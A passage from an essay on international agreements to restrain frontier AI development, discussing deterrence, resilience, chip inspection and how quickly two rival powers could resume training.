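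Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison supports their claim that states will attack a rival's technology, but inspectors also lost most of their access in Iran because of the strikes. B could shut inspectors out in the same way, and it would have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Keeping the ability to resume

Some researchers would rather reduce the threat posed by a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If A could withstand whatever B did with a new model, B would gain less by cheating,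 and A would feel less pressure to attack early. Halving B's gain would halve the loss needed to deter cheating. But nobody knows how much protection would be enough against a superintelligent system.

An agreement between two great powers, A and B, depends mainly on what each could do if the other broke it. A will restrain itself only if it believes it could resume AI training before B gained a decisive lead. But to be able to resume, A would have to keep chips and staff that it could also use to cheat.

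Scher and colleagues considered this trade-off when writing their draft. If states dismantled their chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. But the world would lose all the useful work those chips could do. Their draft instead lets states keep existing chips under inspection and lets the council limit how many new ones the world produces each year.

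A only needs to be able to resume training about as quickly as B. If both keep a million H100s ready for training, either could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. With only 29,000 each ready, they would need 100 days, and inspectors would have time to notice. Equal reductions would preserve the balance while giving both sides more warning. The United States would find equality hard to accept, because it would have to give up its lead in computing power.

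How quickly a state can resume depends on its researchers as well as its chips. During a long halt, researchers find other jobs and forget skills, so a government that secretly kept a team together would have a head start that counting chips could not reveal.
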